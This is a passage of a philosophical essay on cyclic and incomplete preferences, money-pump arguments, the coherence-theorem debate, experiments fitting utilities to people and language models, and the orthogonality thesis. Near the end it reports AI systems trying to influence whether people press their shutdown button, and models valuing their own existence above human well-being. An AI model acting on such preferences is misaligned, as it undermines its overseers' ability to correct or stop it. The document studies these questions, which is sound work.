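We can keep transitivity by giving up one of the other judgements. If the badness of a pain is its intensity times its duration, every step except the last makes things worse, the last makes no difference, and the hangnail is worse than the torture. If badness is instead intensity times t/(t + 1), where t is the duration in years, the badness starts at 66.7 and rises to 93.5 after five steps. The sixth step lowers it to 93.3, and the hangnail scores about 1. Both formulas give a complete ranking of pains, but each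 conflicts with something most people find obvious.

Temkin explains how "better than" could fail to be transitive by distinguishing two views of goodness. On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on its own features. On the Essentially Comparative View, it also depends on what we are comparing the outcome with. Duration might then matter a great deal when we compare two kinds of torture, but very little when we compare torture with a hangnail. Michael Huemer replies that if "better" means "having a higher degree of goodness", it must be transitive, because "greater than" is transitive for numbers. That reply assumes the Internal Aspects View, so Temkin can reject it.

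John Broome distrusts intuitions about very large numbers, which has some force here, since nobody can imagine 10³⁰ years of anything. He also regards transitivity as part of the meaning of "better". Dorr and colleagues support this second claim with an invented word. If John is "glofer" than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, we know that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means. They allow that people can use "more westerly" so that Tokyo is more westerly than New York, New York than Istanbul, and Istanbul than Tokyo, but they don't count this as a genuine comparative.

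Jacob Nebel and Theron Pummer argue that giving up transitivity would not help enough. Nebel mixes good experiences into the series, so that anyone who accepts every step must say that something good is worse than something that isn't good. Pummer objects that people who accept the cycle to avoid sharp boundaries still face one. Some duration of pain at intensity 99 would be worse than the two years of torture, but according to Temkin, no duration at intensity 1 would be. So at some point, lowering the intensity by one point must take us from a pain that would be worse than the torture if it lasted long enough to one that would not, even if "worse than" isn't transitive.

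Another response is that some step in the chain makes things neither better nor worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incommensurable values describes how Parfit and Chang use this idea against a similar argument about ever larger populations with ever poorer lives. If two neighbouring populations are on a par, the chain breaks there. But they must stay on a par however large we make the second, or a larger version would be better than the first and restore the chain. Chang admits that parity doesn't usually persist like this, since a large enough pay rise makes one career better than another, but she thinks it may persist in a spectrum.

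Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, argues that at least some of these arguments arise from vagueness. In *Degrees of Commensurability and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2022), Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that some steps lead to something merely "almost better", a relation that can form cycles. The flats example shows how such a cycle could form. Suppose there are 100 items and 100 criteria, and each criterion starts its ranking one item further along than the previous one and wraps round. Every item then beats the next on 99 of the 100 criteria, and the last beats the first by the same margin. Each step looks nearly certain, although no single criterion contains a cycle.

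### Paying to end up where one started

Even if "better than" is transitive, people may have cyclic preferences. The academic's three contracts make the simplest money pump. She starts with the full professorship. The dean offers to swap it for the assistant professorship for $20, and she agrees because she prefers the higher salary. She pays another $20 to swap that for the associate professorship, and a third $20 to get the full professorship back. She is now $60 poorer with the same contract, and the dean can start again because she would still pay for the assistant professorship.

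This kind of exploitation works only if the agent is willing to pay for what she prefers. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another should give up at least some small amount to get the one they prefer.

She can avoid this scheme if she knows all the offers in advance and thinks ahead. Suppose the first two swaps are free and the last costs $20. She can predict that she would accept the last swap, so accepting the second would leave her with the full professorship and $20 less. She prefers the assistant professorship to that, so she accepts the first swap, refuses the second and keeps her money. Working back from the last choice in this way is called backward induction.

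Gustafsson changes the scheme so that foresight no longer helps:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | full professorship, less $20 | she gets the second offer |
| Second | associate professorship | she gets the third offer |
| Third | assistant professorship | she keeps the full professorship |

She would accept the third offer, because she prefers being an assistant professor to being a full professor. If she refused the second offer, she would therefore end up as an assistant professor, so she would accept it and become an associate professor. If she refused the first offer, then, she would become an associate professor, and she would rather pay $20 to be a full professor. So she pays at once for a contract she already has, although she could have kept it for free by refusing all three offers.

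A common objection to backward induction is that it assumes people will still choose rationally after they have made a mistake. Gustafsson's scheme avoids this assumption because the recommended choice at every stage ends the bargaining. If a uniform change of a penny never alters the agent's preferences, a longer version of the scheme can make her pay over a million dollars.

No real dean is likely to behave like this. Gustafsson replies that whether someone's preferences are rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet. Someone who thinks rationality is about doing well in likely situations can reject this premise, and then the argument shows only that cyclic preferences carry a risk.

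### Sticking to a plan

The academic could decide at the start to refuse every offer and then stick to that plan, an approach Edward McClennen called resolute choice. But when the third offer arrives, she prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship. Gustafsson holds that refusing the offer would be irrational because it would go against her own preference. If making the plan has changed her preferences, she has escaped by giving up the cycle, and the argument's conclusion is that she should give it up. If the plan makes her unable to accept, she also had the option at the start of binding herself, and the dean can charge for that option too.

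These replies assume what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the premise that what it is rational to do at any point depends only on what one can still reach from there. Defenders of resolute choice must deny this and hold that a good plan can justify a step that would otherwise be wrong. It counts in their favour that the resolute academic leaves with $20 more. But her preference for assistant over full then has no effect on what she does, and it is hard to see why we should still say she has it.

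The same premise matters for Allais's problem, in which a prudent person prefers A to B but D to C. Suppose she has D, which pays 500 million francs on tickets 2 to 11 and nothing on the others. She prefers this to C, which pays 100 million on tickets 1 to 11. Suppose she would also prefer a certain 100 million to 10 chances in 11 of 500 million. If the ticket drawn is one of the first 11, she will be offered a certain 100 million in exchange for her gamble. She knows she would accept, so unless the offer is cancelled, D will give her the same payoffs as C. She therefore pays a small sum to cancel it, although she could have kept D for free by refusing both the cancellation and the swap.

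Someone who prefers the 10 chances in 11 will lose money to the same scheme if she starts with A, a certain 100 million. For example, Buchak's agent with the risk function p² values that gamble at 1.65 and a certain 100 million at 1. Knowing that a later swap would turn A into B, the agent pays to prevent the swap. A resolute agent would turn down the later offer. So the defender of independence must assume separability here, just as the critic of cycles must.

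Gustafsson has a weaker argument for continuity. The traveller who puts survival first will pay a fixed sum to remove any risk of death, however small. An exploiter can therefore get that sum while giving up almost nothing. But the traveller does get a slightly lower risk of death in return, so this is not quite a money pump.

### Counting outcomes more finely

The academic might also say that having the full professorship, less $20, is a different outcome if she could have kept the professorship for free. She could prefer the full professorship, less $20, to the associate professorship except in that case. She would then refuse the dean's first offer.

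It can be reasonable to count the same option as different outcomes depending on the alternative. Gustafsson discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look cyclic, but staying at home would make him a coward only if the alternative were mountaineering. If we count staying at home in each case as a separate outcome, he ranks staying at home without cowardice first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then staying at home as a coward.

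As with the lie to the booking clerk, however, redescribing outcomes without limit makes all behaviour fit some utility function. Suppose we describe each outcome by the full history of offers and choices that led to it, so no two histories share an outcome. We can then assign 1 to the history the agent produces and 0 to all the others. An academic who keeps paying the dean maximizes a function built this way, as does a machine that only twitches, so no choice could count as a mistake.

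Gustafsson limits how finely we can distinguish outcomes by treating two as the same exactly when rationality requires us to be indifferent between them. People may care about cowardice, but he thinks it is irrational to care for its own sake about having missed a cheaper deal, because the loss is already in the past. He acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory of rationality. Hume's followers can't accept it, since they deny that reason can tell us what to care about. The money pump argument therefore can't refute cyclic preferences by appealing to consistency alone. It also needs the claim that some differences are not worth caring about, similar to Parfit's claim about pain on future Tuesdays.

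### Trading across a gap

Raz's careers can be used to show how a money pump works when a ranking has gaps. An agent starts with the better-paid legal career (A+) and trades it for the musical career (B), which is not worse than A+. She then trades B for the original legal career (A), which is not worse than B. Her preferences allowed both trades, but she has lost $1,000 in salary.

But they didn't require either trade. She could have kept A+ or stopped at B, so the exploiter can't count on a profit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several reasons why she might stop. Nien-hê Hsieh points out that careers go well only if people commit to them, so constant switching defeats the purpose of choosing either. Chang thinks that committing to one of two options on a par can create a new reason to stay with it. Broome thinks she can change her mind and end up worse off without being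 irrational, as long as she disowns her earlier choice. He finds it puzzling only if she endorses both choices at once.

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed that an agent without a single ranking should never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. An agent who trades A+ for B has turned down A+, so she then refuses A, which is worse than A+, and keeps B.

If her strict preferences are transitive and she knows the offers in advance, the rule never makes her act against a preference. Suppose it did. It would have to rule out some option X because X is worse than an option she refused earlier, and leave her only options worse than X. By transitivity, everything available to her would then be worse than the option she refused, and she would have foreseen this and not refused it. An agent who doesn't know the offers in advance may still lose out, but Thornley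 blames this on her ignorance and not on her preferences.

Gustafsson has a stronger scheme, in which an agent with gaps seems forced to pay. Suppose she has A, and that differences of $40 or less never settle the comparison between A and B. She gets these offers in order, each only if she has refused the ones before:

1. She can pay $20 to keep A and end the bargaining.
2. She can pay $40 to keep A and end the bargaining.
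3. She can swap A for B.
4. She can swap A for B with $20 less, or keep A for free.

At the fourth offer, she might choose either option. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with B and $20 less, and couldn't lead to anything better than B, so a cautious agent would accept B. At the second offer, she is then choosing between B and A with $40 less, and might again choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with A and $40 less, and couldn't lead to anything better than A with $20 less. So she pays the $20, although she could have kept A for free.

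Thornley's rule prevents this too. Once she has refused to pay $20, she won't pay $40, and once she has refused B, she won't accept B with $20 less. Refusing the first offer can then lead only to A or B, so she has no reason to pay.

Gustafsson objects that by the fourth offer, B at its full value is no longer available, so having refused it shouldn't matter. He has a good case that rationality doesn't require her to follow the rule. But Thornley needs only the weaker claim that rationality permits her to follow it and that she can predict she will. Gustafsson replies that whether her first refusal is rational can't depend on what she will actually do later. But he accepts that it can depend on what she expects to do, and an agent who reliably follows the rule can expect to keep following it. It is hard to see why she may use such predictions when reasoning about the dean's offers but not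 here.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

Thornley proposed the rule as part of a debate about artificial intelligence. In Arbital's introduction to expected utility, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an agent whose behaviour doesn't fit any utility function must be following a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. An example is paying a cent to flip a switch and another cent to flip it back. Yudkowsky is impressed that many different theorems about avoiding such waste lead to expected utility, and thinks no rival theory has comparable support. Others have inferred that advanced AI systems will behave like expected-utility maximizers.

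The LessWrong forum's index of posts on the subject, *Coherence Arguments*, also lists Thornley's reply, *There are no coherence theorems*. Thornley checked the theorems usually cited and found that none proves an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage don't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which are about sets of bets that guarantee a loss, restrict degrees of belief but not preferences. The complete class theorem does connect avoiding dominated strategies with maximizing expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments are meant to establish the conclusion that Thornley was looking for, but they rely on disputed premises such as separability, so they are not theorems.

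Several readers objected that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. One tried to repair the argument by claiming that an agent with no preference between two things won't mind swapping them in whichever direction helps the exploiter. But an agent that remembers what it has turned down may well refuse the swap.

Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity and for the usual form of independence assume completeness, but his argument against cycles doesn't. Neither does his extension of it to circles in which some steps are ties and at least one is a strict preference. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, cites Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura's result that preferences contain no such circles exactly when we could fill in their gaps to make a complete ranking. For A+, A and B, there are five ways to do this, because B could go above A+, below A, between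 them, or level with either. So the arguments that don't assume completeness support having preferences that could be extended to a complete ranking, but not already having one.

Yudkowsky's side needs a separate argument for completeness to reach the stronger conclusion, while Thornley's side must defend the claim that a capable agent could keep the gaps in its preferences and follow a rule that depends on its past choices.

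John Wentworth has argued both sides of this question. He once described an agent that prefers anchovy pizza when it has anchovy and mushroom pizza when it has mushroom, so it never trades, and he saw nothing wrong with this. In *Why Not Subagents?*, written with David Lorell, he says that his earlier view was a mistake and that incomplete preferences do imply a dominated strategy.

Refusing every trade can be wasteful. Suppose an agent cares about knowledge and happiness but has no exchange rate between them. If a fair coin lands heads, it can give up 1 unit of knowledge for 3 of happiness. If the coin lands tails, it can give up 1 unit of happiness for 3 of knowledge. The agent can't rank either trade against refusing. But a plan to accept whichever trade comes up has an expected gain of 1 unit of each, so the plan to refuse both is dominated. The agent can avoid the dominated plan without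 adopting an exchange rate if it compares whole plans before the coin lands.

Petersen turns this into a general rule. The agent sets aside any plan that is worse than another available plan, and breaks ties between the rest by avoiding plans that were worse than something available earlier. Petersen proves that an agent whose preferences contain none of the forbidden circles never ends up with a dominated result if it follows this rule and knows what choices it will face. The same holds under uncertainty if the agent's plans don't affect the probabilities of events. It holds even if they do, provided the agent uses a suitable form of backward induction.

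Philosophers are still discussing how such agents should choose between gambles. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, examine a principle that requires people to prefer a gamble if it gives them the same chances of better things. This principle is essentially Hare's reason for taking the left box.

### Whether the gaps make any difference

Critics also say that an agent following such a rule behaves as though it had a complete ranking. Someone who sees the agent trade A+ for B and then refuse A can explain both choices by supposing that it ranks B first, A+ second and A third. This loss of freedom is called trammelling.

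An AI system with complete preferences will often prefer either that people press its shutdown button or that they don't, and it may then try to influence them. Thornley proposes giving the system a gap between these two outcomes instead. The first commenter on Petersen's post objected that the system might choose a plan at the start, either one in which people press the button or one in which they don't, and then act to keep to it. Safety depends on what the system does after choosing, not on whether another plan would also have been acceptable.

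Petersen's post had already given the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it could just as well have gone to the water. This counters the claim that the mule secretly has a complete ranking. If we added a little more hay, a merely indifferent mule would choose the hay every time, but a mule that can't compare the two might still choose the water. The example doesn't address the worry about shutdown, though, because that danger comes from what the system does after it has started on a course of action.

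Unexpected options can make such an agent's choices look more complete, but only up to a point. Petersen proves that if no new outcomes become available, the agent stays free to choose arbitrarily between the outcomes that were acceptable at the start. Petersen also proves that if new outcomes do appear, the agent stays free to choose between the best members of different groups, provided it can rank the outcomes within each group but not across groups. Raz's careers don't divide into such groups, so this second result doesn't apply to them. A large enough pay rise makes law better than music, so the better-paid legal career is comparable with both the original legal career and the musical one, although those two are not comparable with each other.

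By 2026 some participants had turned from theorems to the question of which agents people will build. Some argue that for any capable agent with gaps in its preferences, there is a similarly capable and often simpler one with complete preferences. Others reply that even complete preferences need not make an AI system dangerous, because its utility function could cover how it acts as well as what results. For example, it might give a low value to any history in which the system breaks the law. This redescribes outcomes, as the academic wanted to do, but to capture a distinction that people have good reason to care about.

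## What experiments show about the preferences of people and language models

Cycles and gaps in an agent's preferences rule out even an ordinal utility function, whether or not they are irrational, so it matters how often real agents have them. Experimenters mostly have to infer preferences from choices, which is difficult because people often choose differently when offered the same options twice.

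### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce cycles in people's preferences. He used five gambles, each printed on a card that showed a prize and a partly black disc. The player won the prize if a spinner stopped on black.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
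| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards gave the prizes in figures but showed the chances only as black areas, so a difference of 1/24 was hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore it and take the larger prize, which would lead them to choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. The difference in chance between a and e is obvious, so the same people would choose e over a. This rule combines Tom's dictionary order with the tea drinker's threshold, since people compare the chances of winning first and turn to the prizes only if the difference in chance is too small to matter.

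Tversky gave 18 Harvard undergraduates a preliminary test and kept the eight whose answers fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time. By this measure, six of the eight had cyclic preferences, and the result was statistically significant for five. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time.

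Because of the screening, we can't use these figures to estimate how common cycles are. Tversky also tested 36 students he had not screened, in a single session, and 13 showed the pattern. Only six did so when he doubled the differences in chance, which made them harder to ignore.

Tversky also found cycles when students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Among 15 students selected from 36, about 31% of the sets of three applicants produced a cycle, compared with the 20% he would have expected from random variation. None of the students had noticed. When one student saw his own cycles, he said he must have made a mistake, but he called the threshold rule a reasonable way to choose after Tversky explained it.

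### A cycle or a changing ranking

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argues that Tversky's measure can indicate a cycle where there is none. In its example, a student meets his adviser three times a week, at the alumni centre (A), the library (B) or the coffee shop (C). The adviser always prefers the place nearest to where she has just taught, so her ranking is ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. Over the term, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Tversky's measure would count this as a cycle, although she has a ranking every day. Majority voting produced the same apparent cycle among Mira's flats, with criteria in place of days.

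Another adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. Tversky's measure gives her the ranking ABC, but no series of changing rankings could produce these figures. If she always chose according to her ranking at the time, she would rank B above A on at most 10% of occasions and C above B on at most 10%. Her ranking would be ABC on the remaining 80% or more, so she would choose A over C at least 80% of the time rather than 70%.

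In general, if someone's choices always come from some ranking, even one that changes, then

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1,

where P is the proportion of times the person makes that choice. For the first adviser, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is just allowed. For the second, it is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. With five options there are 20 inequalities of this kind, and a mixture of linear orders can explain the choices exactly when all 20 hold.

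Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight students. Six broke at least one inequality, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount. The student who chose e over a in 85% of trials broke six inequalities, but so slightly that someone with changing rankings could stray that far by chance about a third of the time. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had shown in 1985 that Tversky used the wrong statistical distribution, and that only one of his cycles was significant even by his own measure. At least 110 later studies still cited him as having demonstrated violations of transitivity or rational choice.

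Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, without screening them. They used Tversky's gambles with the prizes adjusted to 2007 dollars, a second set with equal average winnings, and a third with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Each student chose between every pair of gambles in each set 20 times. Of the 54 sets of choices, only two violated the inequalities significantly, about as many as chance alone would produce. Both came from the same student, so that student may have had a real cycle.

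These results show that changing rankings could explain the choices, but not that they do. A person with a fixed cycle who makes a mistake on one choice in three would produce exactly the first adviser's figures. In simulations, the test detected 77% of randomly generated patterns that broke the inequalities, but a mild cycle might be harder to detect. The dispute has continued, and *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024) compares competing explanations for intransitive choices. Still, the evidence that people have stable cycles is weak, even though Tversky designed his gambles to produce them.

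A changing ranking also makes it hard to assign a person one utility function. The adviser has a different function on each day of the week. We could give her a single function by counting "coffee near my classroom" and "coffee far from my classroom" as different outcomes. That seems right in her case, because she cares about distance. Nobody knows what the corresponding difference would be for Tversky's students.

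### Looking for gaps

If an experiment makes people choose between two gambles, someone who has no view about which is better must still pick one, and the experimenter records a preference where there is a gap. Repeating the question doesn't reveal the gap, because someone who considers the gambles equally good, or whose ranking changes, might also choose each one half the time. Experimenters therefore offer a third option.

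In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) asked students in Maastricht to choose between two urns of red and black balls, with a prize of €15 for drawing the right colour. Students could also let a fair random device choose the urn. The first urn's contents were known and changed by five balls from one question to the next, so the chance of winning fell from 100% to 0% over 21 questions. The second urn held an unknown mixture that stayed the same. Because the first urn gets steadily worse, a student with complete preferences can find the two urns equally good at most once, and should use the random device at most once.

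Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 students who made plainly bad choices, such as turning down a certain prize. Of the 35 students in the main analysis, 48% used the device at least twice. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this result, since 90% of a different group used the device at most once when a certain €7.50 replaced the unknown urn.

People may also like to randomize for its own sake, or because a coin toss protects them against the unknown urn. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added an experiment to separate these motives from gaps in preferences. Again, about half the participants made choices that the standard models with complete preferences could not explain. Of these, about half (roughly a quarter of all participants) behaved as if they had gaps, about a third as if they liked randomizing, and the rest in a way that fitted both explanations.

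Another method is to let people pay to postpone a decision. Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer found in 2006 that people postponed choices between a gamble and a certain sum even when postponing had a small cost. In a 2021 experiment by Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues, 35% of participants used a similar option when choosing between headsets. But a person might pay for more time because she expects to work out which headset she prefers, in which case the gap in her preferences is only temporary.

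In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 online participants to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise, and another paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same, or say "I don't know how I rank" them.

It is difficult to give people a reason to answer honestly. Nielsen and Rigotti used each person's answers to estimate their tastes, then paid them according to what the estimate predicted they would choose in a question they had never seen. People who were unsure had a reason to say so, because the estimate ignored questions answered "I don't know", whereas a guess could have distorted it.

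Although 39% of participants said at least once that they didn't know, this happened in only about 3% of all comparisons. Participants seem to have understood the difference between a gap and a tie, since when both gambles were the same, 93% reported a tie and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. Ties were most common between similar gambles, while gaps tended to occur between very different ones, which fits Raz's example of law and music.

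Gaps were more common in harder questions. Nielsen and Rigotti gave another 200 people gambles whose payoffs were partly hidden or written as complicated sums, and 76% of these people reported a gap. This suggests that people have gaps more often than the simple gambles showed, although some of the additional gaps came from missing information and would disappear if people knew the payoffs.

Uncertainty about the word of the day explained few of the gaps in participants' preferences. Participants who were sure how likely the word was to be a verb reported gaps almost as often as those who were unsure (36% and 43%), and telling people the exact probability hardly changed the overall rate. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that the gaps come mainly from imprecise tastes, which a set of utility functions can represent.

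The same participants also answered every question without the options of a tie or "I don't know". About 4.0% of these forced choices violated transitivity, compared with 1.7% of the strict preferences stated when people had all four options. The second figure rises to 3.3% if we include violations that involve ties. Forcing people to choose therefore makes their preferences look less consistent than they are.

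People also reversed 14% of their strict preferences between the two versions. These reversals were most common in the questions where other people said they didn't know, so some probably reflect gaps that people hadn't noticed. If every reversal counts as a gap, 98% of participants had at least one. But a reversal could equally be a slip or a changed ranking, so the true share could be between 39% and 98%.

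### Fitting utilities to language models

Researchers have run similar tests on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed each of 23 models (18 open-source and 5 proprietary) two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B".

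A model may give different answers to the same question, so Mazeika and colleagues recorded how often it chose each outcome. They also swapped the order of the outcomes and combined the results. The 124,750 possible pairs were too many to test, so a program picked those likely to be most informative.

They then fitted a random utility model of a kind that the psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced in the 1920s. It treats the utility of each outcome x as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is the probability that x's draw is higher:

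P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x's mean is 1 higher than y's and each variance is 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), so the language model should choose x about 84% of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the recorded choices, and the means then serve as the utilities.

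The formula always predicts that the outcome with the higher mean will be chosen more than half the time, so it cannot reproduce a cycle like the first adviser's. The more such cycles a model's answers contain, the worse the fitted utilities will predict those answers. Mazeika and colleagues therefore tested the utilities on comparisons they had not used in the fitting.

Mazeika and colleagues also measured transitivity directly, by sampling sets of three outcomes and calculating the probability of a cycle. A model that answered at random would produce cycles 25% of the time, because the choices between the three pairs can combine in eight ways, two of which are cycles. For the largest models the probability was below 1%, and it was generally lower for models that did better on a standard test of knowledge. Larger models also gave more decisive answers, which the researchers interpret as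 a sign that the models' preferences are more complete.

The evidence for completeness is much weaker than the evidence for transitivity. The models had no way to say "I don't know", so the experiment could not have revealed a gap in their preferences, just as forced choices could not reveal one in people. Decisiveness is also an imperfect substitute for completeness. Mazeika and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that decisive answers might still be arbitrary.

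Later work has found a similarly good fit in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GLM-5.1, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-Plus on outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic.

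### Wording and order

Swapping the order of the options and combining the results prevents a preference for the first option from affecting the ranking, but it also hides that preference. A model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome exactly half the time, so the method would treat the model as indifferent between all of them.

Models have biases of this kind. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) asked models to choose between names, cities and numbers, using 50 different wordings of the request. Some wordings brought out a particular preference and others suppressed it. If a wording made models favour the first of two names, it usually made them favour the first of two cities too.

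The order in which answers are listed can even reverse a study's conclusion. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained models on different mixtures of opinions and measured how the mixture affected their agreement with various statements. Listing the possible answers in the opposite order, while still numbering them upwards from 1, reversed the direction of the effect in most cases. The models seem to have learned to favor certain labels, whatever answers those labels stood for. The study also found that models without this training were sensitive to order.

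However, Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found that nine open-weight models had fairly stable preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. The choice of model affected the answers more than changes in wording or order did, and different models often had different favourites. These results may be compatible with the others, because in both people and models a slight preference between two names is easier to overturn than a strong preference between two flights. The order and wording of questions also affect people's moral judgements, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out.

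A model's ranking may also change with the context, as the adviser's changed with the day. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), models chose the funnier of two jokes, sometimes after being told to play a professional comedian, and decided whom to sacrifice in moral dilemmas. Several underlying rankings predicted their choices better than one did. A single utility function that predicts most of a model's choices may therefore combine several rankings.

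### What a good fit shows

When a utility function fits a model's choices well, one ranking can summarize its choices among the outcomes tested. This doesn't show that the model is trying to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. A program that always picks whichever option comes first in the alphabet never produces a cycle or a gap, and a utility function predicts its choices perfectly. A formalist about utility might accept that this program prefers apples to pears, but a realist would want evidence that the ranking affects what the program does when it isn't asked to compare them.

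*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* fitted utilities to language models' answers and used the resulting rankings in experiments on the models' behaviour. The outcomes the models said they preferred failed to work as incentives. So even a ranking that predicts over 94% of a model's answers may be a poor guide to how it will act.

How well the utilities fit also doesn't determine whether the ranking is good. If a model reversed all its answers, every fitted utility would change sign, and the new utilities would predict the new answers equally well. Mazeika and colleagues report that some models valued their own existence above human well-being. The researchers found this disturbing, but those preferences counted towards coherence like any others. They had to choose a standard to decide what a model's utilities should be, and in one experiment they altered a model's utilities to match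 the values of a citizens' assembly.

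## Whether final goals can be drawn as an axis against intelligence

A capable language model could give consistent answers about any ranking of outcomes, so an agent's intelligence may have little to do with what it wants. Bostrom defended a similar claim in 2012 and named it the orthogonality thesis. He described intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so that nearly any level of intelligence could go with nearly any final goal.

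In "The Superintelligent Will", Nick Bostrom describes a graph with intelligence on one axis and motivation on the other, where each point is a possible agent. But an axis puts things in order, and philosophers disagree about whether goals have an order. If they don't, it is unclear what the motivation axis measures, and some claims about intelligence and goals may make no sense.

### Bostrom's graph

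Bostrom allows that some points on the graph may be empty. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal. An agent also doesn't have a goal unless the goal affects its decisions, which takes processing power. And an intelligent agent that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis covers only which agents are logically possible, and Bostrom notes that giving a superintelligent system a particular goal could still be hard in practice.

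In *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), the blogger Lincoln Cannon compares this text with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published two years later. In the book, Bostrom no longer calls the constraints "weak", and his statement of the thesis leaves out the word "axes", but the sentences leading up to it still describe two axes and a graph.

Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire would support the orthogonality thesis, because no amount of knowledge could then give an agent a new final goal, but Bostrom doesn't rely on this view. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be very intelligent without forming those beliefs. It might also work so differently from a human that it has nothing like beliefs or desires.

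### The objection that goals have no order

The LessWrong post *Proposal* recommends avoiding words such as "distance", "axis" and "orthogonal" when discussing abstract ideas, because they suggest a geometry that the ideas may not have. A commenter applied this to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, arguing that intelligence is a quantity, since one agent can have more of it than another, but that goals are separate items we can count, like countries. The commenter concluded that we can't plot goals because they "are not ordered".

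We could list goals in some order along an axis and plot them against intelligence, but a trend in the graph may come only from the order we chose. Suppose that the least intelligent of three agents wants to go to Amsterdam, the next to Bangkok and the most intelligent to Cardiff. If we list the cities alphabetically, the points rise steadily from left to right. If we list them by distance from London (Cardiff, Amsterdam, Bangkok), the points no longer do so, although the agents are the same. The relabelling proof shows that we can't tell from the form of the goals which order is right.

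The objection goes too far if it means that we can't draw goals at all. Using Durand and colleagues' circle of goals over three outcomes, we can plot agents on the surface of a cylinder, with height representing intelligence and position around the cylinder representing the goal. Mira and Lena stay the same angle apart, however intelligent each is. An agent can move straight up, becoming more intelligent without changing its goal, which is what Bostrom wanted from his graph, but no goal is at the left or right end.

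With more outcomes, goals need more than one coordinate. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes the thesis in these terms, saying that "the knowledge and value dimensions are orthogonal". It traces the separation to classical decision theory, in which we can change an agent's utilities without changing its probabilities. Several value dimensions do not produce a single ranking of goals, for the same reason that scores for knowledge and happiness left some goals unranked.

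### Orthogonality as a claim about what is possible

The commenter who raised the objection also suggested understanding the thesis without an axis, as the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal.

Let I be the set of levels of intelligence and G the set of goals. Let P be the set of pairs (i, g) for which some possible agent has both intelligence i and goal g. The thesis is that P contains nearly all the pairs we can form from I and G. We can picture a spreadsheet with a row for each level, a column for each goal, and a tick for each pair in P. Rearranging the columns moves the ticks but doesn't add or remove any, so the thesis doesn't depend on the order of the goals.

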